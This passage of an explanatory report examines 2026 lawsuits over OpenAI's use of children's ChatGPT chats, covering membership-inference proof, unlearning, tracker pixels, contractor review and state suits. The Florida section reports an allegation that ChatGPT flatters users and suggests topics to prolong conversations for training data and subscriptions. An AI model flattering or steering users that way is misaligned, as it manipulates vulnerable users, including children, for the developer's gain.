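OpenAI doesn't publish the share of chats it selects, so a family can't tell which row applies. They would also learn little from a negative result, because the test misses 86% of the chats OpenAI used.

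False positives are common even in more favourable conditions. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half of the candidate texts were in the training data, yet 287 of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most strongly were not.

### Why a test on ChatGPT would not be proof

The example above assumes that the false alarm rate is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that it isn't known for ChatGPT. Measuring it would require training the same model without the chat, probably many times, and counting how often the test still flagged the chat. Outsiders lack the data and money to do this, and even OpenAI would find it extremely expensive.

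An easier approach is to run the test on texts that OpenAI cannot have used, such as chats written after it finished training the model. But newer chats may contain different events, music or slang. That alone may make them harder for the model to predict, which would make the test seem more reliable than it is.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that the tests also often flag texts that merely resemble a training text, and argued that a defendant could use these errors to discredit the tests before a judge or jury. Many 12-year-olds ask about acne in much the same words, so a test could flag the Doe daughter's question even if OpenAI had trained only on another girl's.

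Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof, including one that relies on a random code planted in the text beforehand. Suppose a mother's computer picks one of a million equally likely codes and she puts it in a chat. If the model was not trained on that code, the chance that it will rank the code among the 10,000 most probable is at most 1%, which can be calculated without retraining the model. But a code that appears once may affect the model too little to detect, and OpenAI's filters may remove it. The method also can't be used on chats that the Doe children have already written, unless they happen to contain something equally random.

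Watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in word choice, is even less practical for a family. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the pattern is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries it, but one child's chats would be a tiny fraction of OpenAI's data.

The remaining kind of proof is a long, unpredictable passage from the chat that the model reproduces. This needs no estimate of a false alarm rate, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data. They identified those parts by matching the output to text from the web, so the study did not show whether the model could repeat users' private chats. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since.

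This kind of proof will probably never exist for a chat that appeared only once in the training data. Hayes and colleagues checked the 713 texts that their test had correctly flagged as training data, and even the easiest to recover would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A family also has to rule out more ordinary explanations. If ChatGPT reminds the girl that she worries about her skin, it is most likely using its memory feature. The family would need to see a passage from her chats appear in an account with no access to them. The passage would also have to be distinctive, since a model can write "why does everything make me angry" without having been trained on her message.

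### Why deleting a chat does not remove its influence

If a child deletes a chat before OpenAI prepares a training dataset, the chat may never get into one, but deleting it after training doesn't change the model's weights. Each weight reflects a great many examples, so the weights contain no separate entry for her chat that OpenAI could erase.

The surest way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but too expensive for modern models. OpenAI will not retrain a model for one child, though it can leave her chat out of the next model it trains from scratch. Once OpenAI retires the old model, little of the chat's influence should remain, unless the company trained the new model on text the old one produced.

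In unlearning, the cheaper alternative, developers adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, while trying to keep its other abilities. In tests by Wei and colleagues, none of three unlearning methods achieved both. As the models lost the target texts, they also got worse on similar texts that the researchers wanted to keep. Making a chatbot forget one girl's account of an eating disorder could therefore slightly worsen its answers to others who ask about eating disorders.

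A family that could not prove OpenAI had used a chat would also have trouble proving that OpenAI had removed it, because it is hard to check that unlearning has worked. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model may pass a standard test and still reveal information it was meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about questions in other languages.

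### Orders to delete models

A regulator can avoid the problem of removing one child's data by requiring a company to destroy the whole model. In March 2022, the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that they had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without parental permission. The companies had to delete the information illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

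Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies this as the first COPPA case to end with an order for algorithmic disgorgement. The later Edmodo case ended with a similar order.

Kurbo is a limited precedent for OpenAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC did not accuse Kurbo of training or using algorithms with the children's data. The companies may therefore have had little or nothing to destroy. They also agreed to the terms, so the case did not test whether a judge would impose them on an unwilling company. Destroying a general-purpose model trained mostly on other data would be far more drastic, and the FTC might instead accept the removal of children's chats from future training.

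*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the Kurbo order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's information. Read literally, the same wording in an order against OpenAI would cover a ChatGPT model if the company had unlawfully used even one chat from a child under 13 to train it. The FTC could show this from dataset and training records, without having to detect the chat's influence on the model or recover any of the chat from it.

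## Two other 2026 suits by ChatGPT users: advertising trackers and human reviewers

ChatGPT users filed two other suits in 2026 over the harm that private conversations can do when someone outside OpenAI sees them, even if the conversations never influence a model. One is about software on the ChatGPT website that allegedly sends queries to Meta and Google, and the other is about contract workers who read people's chats.

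### The tracker suit and its replacement

Saje Lim, a California resident, sued OpenAI Global LLC on 5 May 2026 in the Northern District of California, the same federal court as the Doe case. She alleged that tracking code on the ChatGPT site sent users' queries and identifying information to Meta and Google without the users' consent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described the case as one of the first federal suits over disclosing what people type into AI chatbots.

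Lim withdrew her case on 13 May, eight days after filing it, according to p4sc4l's *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a machine-written commentary that cites the court docket. The dismissal was without prejudice, so she may sue again, and no judge had ruled on her claims.

On the same day, Lim's lawyers filed a very similar case in San Diego for another user, Amargo Couture (Couture v. OpenAI Global, No. 3:26-cv-03000). Couture's complaint (Bursor & Fisher, *Class Action Complaint*, 2026) contains a key sentence that Top Class Actions (2026) quotes from Lim's. The lawyers seem to have moved the dispute to another court rather than dropped it, though their reason isn't public.

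### How a tracking pixel works

The Facebook Pixel, also called the Meta Pixel, is code that Meta offers to help website owners measure their advertising and show ads to people who have visited their site. Google Analytics reports how visitors find and use a site and can pass that information to Google's advertising products.

According to the Couture complaint, the Pixel works on ChatGPT's site as it does anywhere else:

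1. The user's browser asks OpenAI's server for a page.
2. The page arrives with two sets of code, OpenAI's and Meta's.
3. Meta's code makes the browser send a second message, directly to Meta, about the page or what the user did on it.
4. The browser attaches cookies, small pieces of stored data that help Meta recognise the browser or its owner.

The user sees none of this. On a shop's website, the second message might reveal that someone looked at running shoes, but on ChatGPT it could reveal what a user is worried about.

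The complaint gives the example "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" The question becomes the title of the browser tab, and the Pixel allegedly sends this topic to Meta along with the user's Facebook ID. If the 15-year-old's chat were titled "Stomach aches and school anxiety", Meta would learn what was troubling her without receiving the rest of her message or ChatGPT's reply.

Couture's lawyers give inconsistent accounts of how much text the trackers send. Their headings refer to "query topics", while other passages refer to queries or communications in general. The example supports the narrower claim, that the trackers send query topics. A site owner can configure the Pixel to record additional events, so the code could in principle send more.

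A topic is more sensitive when it arrives with a name. The complaint lists several identifiers that allegedly travel with it:

| Identifier | Recipient | What it reveals, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| c_user cookie | Meta | The Facebook ID of someone logged in to Facebook, unencrypted |
| fr cookie | Meta | An encrypted Facebook ID and a code for the browser |
| _fbp cookie | Meta | A code for the browser |
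| Hashed email address | Google | A scrambled version of the address used to sign up or log in to ChatGPT |
| Secure-3PSID cookie | Google | The user's Google profile ID |

The complaint says Google can "decrypt" the hashed address. "Decrypt" is probably the wrong word, because a hash is designed to be irreversible. But Google can hash the addresses it already knows in the same way and look for a match, which identifies the user just as well.

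Meta would receive less data from a child without a Facebook account, because the complaint says such a visitor's browser sends fewer cookies. Facebook's rules bar 12-year-olds, but a child that age may well have a Google account through her school or parents. The allegations concern only the website, so they may not apply to a child who uses ChatGPT only through the phone app.

Turning off the training setting would not stop a tracker.

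Outsiders can check this allegation much more easily than the training claim in the Doe suit. Most browsers have developer tools that list the messages a page sends, so an expert can type a question into ChatGPT and see where the data goes. This test shows only what the site does that day. According to the original complaint, Couture entered queries about her health and finances during 2025 and 2026, but the complaint does not quote any of them or show a transmission containing one.

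### Why the plaintiffs call it wiretapping

Couture's original complaint makes one claim under the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and two under the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The fourth and last claim combines the right to privacy in California's constitution with intrusion upon seclusion, a claim for highly offensive invasions of someone's private affairs.

Wiretap laws mainly target outsiders who listen in. OpenAI is the intended recipient of a ChatGPT message, so it doesn't intercept the message merely by receiving it. The complaint therefore presents Meta and Google as the eavesdroppers and OpenAI as the company that gave them access. That theory would not work well for a claim about training, since OpenAI trains its models on messages that users sent to OpenAI itself.

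Federal law generally allows an interception if one party to the conversation consents, and OpenAI consented by installing the code. Couture relies on an exception for interceptions intended to further a crime or a civil wrong. She argues that matching her data to existing advertising profiles was such a wrong. California's law requires consent from everyone in the conversation.

One of the two California claims also requires the communication to be confidential. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email or social media posts. Nearly half said they had discussed health topics. These findings help Couture, although people can consider a conversation sensitive and still suspect that other companies see some of it.

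Under these laws, the plaintiffs also don't have to put a price on data. California law provides $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, even if the plaintiff lost nothing. Under the federal law, Couture asks for $10,000, or $100 for each day of violation. If a court found one violation for each of a million Californians (an invented number), the state claim alone would be worth $5 billion, and more if every message counted separately. In the Doe case, by contrast, the payment depends on how much of OpenAI's value came from children's tokens.

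Couture's proposed nationwide class covers anyone whose identifying information and ChatGPT communications OpenAI disclosed to outside companies through the website. It has no age limit, so it includes minors, but the complaint contains no separate argument for them. The two Hawaii children from the Doe case might belong to it if they used the website. They could not join the California subclass, which is limited to California residents who used the site in the state.

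### OpenAI's consent defence

In July 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had agreed to the disclosures when she created an account and accepted the company's privacy policy (Drecksler, 2026, *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit*). OpenAI tells users in the policy that their prompts may go to vendors and service providers.

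Couture rewrote her complaint before the judge had ruled. The new version cites OpenAI's own publicity against it, according to *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026). In a January report, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and said 40 million people a day consult it, and in a June report it said 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. Couture argues that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

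In a second motion to dismiss, filed on 19 August, OpenAI argued that its terms and policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The policy makes no exception for health or budgeting questions. Judge Huff tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November, but no report of a ruling seems to have been published as of early December.

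A motion to dismiss is argued as if the alleged facts were true, so in raising the consent defence OpenAI has not admitted that it sent anyone's queries to Meta or Google.

The defence has at least two weak points. First, Couture alleges that an advertising company adds users' prompts to its own profiles of them, and a user who agrees that a service provider may process her prompts has not obviously agreed to that. Second, OpenAI relies on the user's acceptance of its terms, and the Doe plaintiffs argue that a child's acceptance has no legal effect. If they are right, the defence could succeed against Couture and still fail against a 14-year-old in her proposed class.

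Recent rulings against other companies point in different directions:

- **Express Scripts.** In June 2026, a federal judge allowed a California wiretap claim to proceed against this online pharmacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). The plaintiff had sufficiently alleged that the Pixel let Meta collect health-related information without his consent.
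- **Google.** In July, a judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged tracking of private communications but let the plaintiffs try again. They had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed, as Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports.
- **xAI.** In August, a judge refused to send a user's privacy suit over the chatbot Grok to Texas. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.
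- **Meta.** In October, a judge threw out a suit over the Pixel on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

Couture's case is closest to Express Scripts if she can show that Meta received the topics of her health questions. If she can show this only for a question about football, her case looks more like the Department of Motor Vehicles case. The xAI ruling may help her challenge OpenAI's consent defence, but only if ChatGPT's sign-up screens have similar faults.

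### The people who read chats

On 16 September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegation that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The public summary of the suit does not name the court or the laws the plaintiffs rely on, and no ruling seems to have been reported.

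Two days earlier, the news site 404 Media had revealed an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading users' chats, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The summary doesn't name the programme, but the timing and the allegations make it the likely subject of the suit.

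OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The suit's figure of "millions" is plausible for a workforce of that size. If 300 contractors each read 50 chats a day for 250 days, they would get through 3.75 million in a year. (The inputs are invented.)

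The contractors don't see usernames, but above the prompt they may see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. For the 15-year-old with the stomach aches, that summary could include the town and the wrestling team even if her message mentioned neither, which could make it easier for a stranger to recognise her.

OpenAI says that its Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a chat. Its help pages leave open whether filtering comes before human review, so this partly answers that question, at least for this programme. But OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that the tool can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. The company also acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI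 Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

### Is human review part of training?

According to the available reports, Project Lily is meant to improve OpenAI's models, not to catch dangerous users or investigate abuse. Cox says its purpose is improvement, and Tech Times UK describes the work more specifically as model evaluation.

OpenAI can use the same ratings for evaluation and training. If a contractor gives ChatGPT's reply about stomach aches two points out of five, OpenAI can use the score to compare two models, which changes no weights. It can also use the score in post-training to make similar replies less likely, in which case the girl's chat has influenced a model. The reports establish that contractors rate replies, but not that OpenAI trains on these ratings. The review is for model improvement, possibly including training, and nothing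 in the reports links it to safety monitoring.

The harm alleged in the suit doesn't depend on the answer. If a stranger reads about a girl's panic attacks, she has lost some privacy even if OpenAI discards the rating the same afternoon. Training, however, can take place without anyone reading her message. Deleting a chat may keep it out of a future dataset, but it doesn't restore the privacy she lost if a contractor has already read it.

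Human review should also be easier to prove than training. A system that assigns chats to contractors probably records which chat went to whom, so a single log entry could be enough to prove that somebody opened the girl's conversation. The family would need a court's help to get that entry from OpenAI, as they would with the training datasets.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is that OpenAI discloses human review on its help pages and lets users opt out of it when the purpose is to improve models. A court may still decide that the disclosure is too hard to find. Constantin reports that when 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer before publication and pointed to a help page afterwards. Since OpenAI did not provide that page when first asked, a 13-year-old could hardly be expected to know about it.

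Other AI companies also have people review users' chats. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have the relevant setting on, after it removes account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

Wiretap law seems a poor fit for human review, because the contractors apparently read stored messages, not messages in transit, and they work on OpenAI's behalf. A claim that OpenAI misled its users would fit better. European users may have a stronger argument. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. Removing usernames would not satisfy that duty, though the ruling doesn't bind American courts.

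It is unclear whether the suit's proposed class includes minors. The reports on Project Lily do not mention an exclusion for teenagers' accounts, and the setting that lets OpenAI use chats to improve its models is on by default for those accounts too. Some of the chats that contractors rated may therefore have come from minors, but no published example is known to have come from one.

### The 2023 suit that combined everything

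The Couture and human review suits each concern one way a conversation leaves the user's control. An earlier case, P.M. v. OpenAI, tried to cover almost all of OpenAI's data collection. Sixteen people filed that suit in June 2023, and it led one commentator to propose a "data dividend". Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* named Microsoft and several OpenAI companies as defendants.

The complaint accused OpenAI of secretly scraping 300 billion words from the internet, including personal information (Xie and Poritz, 2023). It also alleged that OpenAI used private information from hundreds of millions of people, "including children of all ages", without their informed consent, according to Legal Dive. The proposed class included people who had never used ChatGPT.

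Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* explains that the complaint challenged the collection of chats under wiretap laws and a federal anti-hacking law. It covered both ChatGPT and other companies' sites with ChatGPT built in. The wiretap argument is stronger for those other sites, where a visitor might not realise that OpenAI receives what she types, than for ChatGPT, where she is writing to OpenAI. Plaintiffs from Illinois also alleged, under that state's biometric privacy law, that OpenAI had used scraped photos of their faces to train its image generator, DALL-E.

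Such a broad case covers people who gave very different permissions. A blogger whose posts OpenAI scraped may never have seen its terms, an adult user accepted them, and a child may have clicked to accept them without the legal power to agree. A defence based on the terms would affect each group differently, making their claims harder to try together. The Doe suit avoids much of this problem by limiting its class to people who accepted the terms as minors.

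No court decided whether the allegations in P.M. were true. The plaintiffs dropped the case in September 2023, again without prejudice, according to *A lawsuit alleging privacy violations by OpenAI was dismissed*, techyes' copy of a report by The Verge.

Two other users, A.T. and J.H., later brought a very similar suit in the same court. Their lawyers' filing, Ram, Yanchunis and McGee's *Class Action Complaint*, named the same defendants, and Knowing Machines' *A.T. v. OpenAI* describes nearly the same wiretap and hacking claims over user data. The outcome is less well documented, but there is no sign that the court decided whether OpenAI had used people's chats unlawfully.

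## Florida and eight other states: children's data in consumer protection suits

Nine state attorneys general, who can sue companies on the public's behalf, sued OpenAI between June and October 2026. They raise children's data to varying degrees, but their main charge is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged suicide, self-harm and violence.

### What Florida alleges about data and training

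Florida sued first, on 1 June, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants. One of its ten counts is about children's data.

The state alleges that OpenAI collected children's ages, locations, audio and video recordings, and health information. It says tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT, but gives no source. To show how freely teenagers confide in AI, it cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 24% of adolescent users had shared personal or private information, such as their real name, location or secrets. It also cites a Florida Atlantic University study in which about 32% of teenage chatbot users said a chatbot had asked them for uncomfortable personal information. Neither figure is specific to ChatGPT.

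Florida's complaint discusses training mostly in its background facts. Florida says ChatGPT saves what users write partly "to better train the chatbot", and that the default setting allows this. Both claims match OpenAI's own description. The complaint is less accurate when it describes ChatGPT as constantly learning from its conversations, since a model's weights don't change while it answers.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations, for example by flattering users and suggesting what to discuss next, because longer conversations bring in more training data and more paid subscriptions. The Doe plaintiffs make a similar allegation about the design, and Florida has the same difficulty proving it. An internal document showing that someone at OpenAI chose a feature for the training data it would produce would be much stronger evidence, but Florida's complaint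 cites none.

Florida does not allege that OpenAI trained on any identified child's chat. Its legal claim about children's data doesn't require that allegation, because collecting a young child's information without a parent's consent can be unlawful whatever the company does with it afterwards.

### Why Florida relies on state law

The data count rests on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A company violates this statute if it breaks another law against unfair or deceptive practices, and the Florida Attorney General argues that COPPA is such a law. On this view, OpenAI broke Florida law by collecting and using data from children under 13 without notifying their parents or getting their verifiable consent.

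Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim, even though state attorneys general can enforce COPPA directly. They must do so in federal court, so Florida probably disclaimed federal claims to keep the case before a state judge and a local jury.

Unlike the Doe plaintiffs, Florida can win on this count without a ruling on whether a child can accept OpenAI's terms. Florida also alleges that OpenAI starts collecting data from people who have no account before they or their parents have seen any terms. A child who only ever used ChatGPT without an account never clicked "Continue" and would not belong to the proposed Doe class.

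Florida may have the most trouble proving that OpenAI had the actual knowledge of young users that COPPA requires. The state infers this knowledge from widespread reporting that preteens use chatbots. That reporting makes it very likely that OpenAI knew it had some users under 13, but OpenAI can argue that the law requires knowledge about particular users. A chat in which a child gives her age, as the Doe daughter reportedly did twice, would be better evidence. Florida's complaint quotes no such chats, but the state could ask OpenAI to search for them during discovery.

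The complaint also says the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. It does not mention the age prediction system OpenAI announced in January. That system estimates age rather than verifying it, so the statement may be technically correct, but a judge would want to know about the system.

### The order Florida wants

Florida asks the court to bar OpenAI from collecting or processing data from children under 13 unless the company first meets five conditions.

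| Condition | Likely effect on ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Written notice of what OpenAI collects from children, how it uses the data and to whom it discloses it | OpenAI would have to explain any training on children's chats beforehand |
| Verifiable parental consent | A child's click would not be enough |
| A reasonable way for parents to review the data and refuse further use | Parents could see what OpenAI holds and stop later training on it |
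| No requirement that a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to use ChatGPT | Perhaps little, since ChatGPT rarely insists on personal details before it answers |
| Reasonable procedures to protect the data | Possibly tighter limits on which contractors can read children's chats |

*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, summarises these conditions as notice, parental consent, a choice to opt out and "meaningful data minimization". The last phrase overstates the requirement. If ChatGPT invites a girl to send a selfie but would also answer without one, the selfie is not a condition of use.

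EPIC also describes the order as covering "minors", but the complaint limits it to children under 13, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports the same limit. If the Doe family lived in Florida, the order would protect the 12-year-old girl but not her 16-year-old brother.

The order would replace OpenAI's opt-out default with parental opt-in for children under 13. Florida does not specifically ask for a new training default for teenagers, or for OpenAI to delete data it has already collected or models trained on it.

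As drafted, the order would apply whether or not OpenAI knew a child's age. A judge might well add a knowledge requirement, because otherwise OpenAI could violate the order whenever a child lied convincingly about their age. Without that requirement, OpenAI would have a strong reason to check everyone's age more strictly. That could mean asking for identity documents, and so collecting more sensitive data from adults to protect children's data.

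### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own state court. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. They describe the collection and use of children's data without proper consent as the suits' secondary claim.

The legal weight of that claim varies by state. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan names only Arkansas and Montana as bringing claims under a privacy statute.

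| State | Role of children's data | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (June) | A count of its own | Consumer protection law, using COPPA's rules |
| Arkansas | A claim of its own | Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act |
| Montana | A claim of its own | Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act |
| Arizona | Background to claims of deception and unfairness | Consumer protection law |
| Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia | Apparently background | Consumer protection law |

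Of the Arizona counts that Zweifel-Keegan lists, the closest to a data claim is the state's claim that offering an addictive product without adequate age verification is unfair. Arizona could win on that count without a ruling on whether OpenAI may train on a teenager's chats. The same is probably true of the five states in the last row, although one of their complaints may include a data count that a short overview left out.

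Arkansas alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's policy lends some support to the retention claim because it sets no fixed limit on how long the company keeps training data.

Arkansas also accuses OpenAI of collecting personal information for targeted advertising. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to teenagers, so the state may have to base this claim on children whom the company mistook for adults, or on trackers like those alleged in the Couture case.

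Zweifel-Keegan quotes a further allegation, that OpenAI collects information "not consistent with the context" of the service or of its relationship with the child or teenager. This allegation could matter most for training. The 15-year-old asks ChatGPT about her stomach aches because she wants an answer. Arkansas could argue that training a commercial model on her question is a different purpose. OpenAI could reply that improving ChatGPT is an ordinary part of running it, and that it states this in its policies. The published accounts don't show whether Arkansas makes this argument.

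### Montana's privacy law

Montana's claim is the most relevant of the eight to the training setting because it depends heavily on consent. The state alleges that OpenAI harvested minors' data and precise location data without consent, and that it used "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

The Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act is a general privacy law that protects both adults and minors. In 2025, the legislature amended it through Senate Bill 297, which widened its scope and strengthened its focus on minors, according to Privado's *US Privacy Laws*.

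The act defines consent as a clear affirmative act, and agreeing to broad terms of use does not count. A teenager's click on "Continue" would therefore be weak evidence of consent to training. Leaving on a setting that OpenAI had turned on by default would be even weaker evidence, because it requires no action from the teenager.

The act requires consent for only some uses of data, however, including the use of sensitive data such as precise location and information revealing a physical or mental health condition. OpenAI could argue that a girl who asks ChatGPT about her panic attacks obviously consents to the processing of her message. That argument is convincing for producing the answer, but much less so for training, which she may not know about. If a court accepted this distinction, OpenAI might have to get Montana users' consent before training on their health chats. The reports on the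 suit mention minors' data in general and do not say whether Montana makes this argument about health data.

Montana will need separate evidence that OpenAI received precise locations. An IP address usually places someone in a town or region, so the state would have to show that OpenAI received more exact data, such as coordinates from a phone.

Montana's rule on design is unusually strict. According to the complaint, as quoted by Zweifel-Keegan, a company may not use a design feature "to significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service without consent from the minor, or from a parent if the minor is under 13. The Doe plaintiffs say that no one under 18 can give OpenAI the permission it needs by clicking. Under Montana's rule, the 16-year-old boy could give valid consent if OpenAI asked him properly, but OpenAI would need their mother's consent for his 12-year-old sister.

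This rule gives Montana a way to challenge features that allegedly draw information out of children, without having to show that the information ended up in a model. Montana would still have to show that a feature, such as ending replies with a question, significantly lengthens minors' use. OpenAI may have run experiments that measured this. Its published average of under 15 minutes a day for teenagers helps its defence a little, but it doesn't show how much shorter their use would be without the feature.

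As with COPPA, much may depend on what OpenAI knew about a user's age. Its age prediction system could hurt the company, because once OpenAI has classified an account as under 18, it can hardly claim it didn't know the user was a minor.

Other states have brought similar claims. Kentucky's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI relies partly on the state's consumer data law. FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* quotes the allegation that the product "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". FPF's *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that state regulators were paying close attention to opt-in consent and to protecting teenagers as well as younger children.

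### What states can get that families can't

Civil penalties are the clearest difference between a state's suit and a family's. A family generally has to show a loss or an unjust gain, or find a law that sets a fixed sum for private plaintiffs. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without valuing anyone's data. If a court found 20,000 Florida users under 13 (an invented number) and counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. If it counted 50 chats per child separately, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a judge could set a much lower figure.

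Arkansas is seeking fines of $10,000 as well, and Stan reports that it wants to double them where the victim was elderly or had a disability. The highest amount sought across the eight suits is $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that the suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That amount helps explain the states' interest in such cases, but it is little evidence of how a court would rule on training data.

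The states can also avoid several obstacles in the Doe case. They don't need a judge to approve a class, and ChatGPT's arbitration clause probably doesn't bind them because they never accepted it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue over the treatment of an employee who had agreed to arbitration, because the agency itself had not agreed to it. Only Montana's attorney general can enforce the state's privacy act, so a family there could not bring the same claim.

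Some privacy laws give a company time to fix a violation before the state can act. Consumer protection laws often do not, according to *5 Key Privacy Enforcement Insights Shared by State Regulators at IAPP’s #GPS25*, from the law firm Wiley. A state that can sue under both may therefore be able to bring a consumer protection claim while the company still has time to fix the privacy violation.

States can also demand documents before they sue, whereas the Doe plaintiffs will probably have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get any. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* that state attorneys general were demanding OpenAI's internal documents on its handling of consumer data and the safety of minors. OpenAI confirmed it was working with them. If those demands cover training datasets, the states may learn whether OpenAI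 filtered out minors' chats long before any family does, though they might have to keep the answer confidential.

Families can ask for court orders as well as money, but a state is better placed to get an order that changes a product for everyone in the state. Zweifel-Keegan lists data deletion among the remedies sought in the October suits, along with penalties and limits on testing advanced AI. A deletion order would cover trained models as well as data only if it named them, as the FTC's order against Kurbo did.

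A court in Montana or Arkansas could also order OpenAI to keep training off for minors by default until someone gives valid consent, if it found that the state's privacy law required this. No published account shows that either state has requested exactly this order. It would normally protect only people in that state, although OpenAI might find it simpler to change the default nationwide.

The main drawback for the families is that civil penalties normally go to the state. A child whose private information OpenAI used unlawfully might get nothing unless the court also ordered restitution.

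### OpenAI's response and the rulings so far

In a statement quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, OpenAI responded to the suit by citing age prediction, a more protective experience for minors, and "tools to monitor their kids' use of AI" for parents. Those tools don't let parents read their children's chats, so they would not meet Florida's condition that parents be able to review the data.

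The company's reply to the October suits was similar. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said ChatGPT has age-specific protections that "many other AI products lack" (Wheatley, 2026, *Multiple states sue OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving parents*). OpenAI also wants AI rules to cover the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Industry-wide rules would make sense for training, since other large developers also train on chats by default. But OpenAI did not explain in either reply, as quoted in the press, why it thinks it is allowed to train on minors' conversations without a parent's verified consent.

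Texas and California also sued OpenAI in the autumn, apparently over matters other than children's data. In October, Texas accused the company of releasing a chatbot that gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's November suit alleges deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. The summary in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) does not mention user data.

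As of early December 2026, no ruling on the children's data claims in any of these suits seems to have been reported. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from advancing its most powerful models without outside oversight while the case continues. Reports of that request don't mention children's data, so even a decision in Florida's favour might leave the training setting unchanged.
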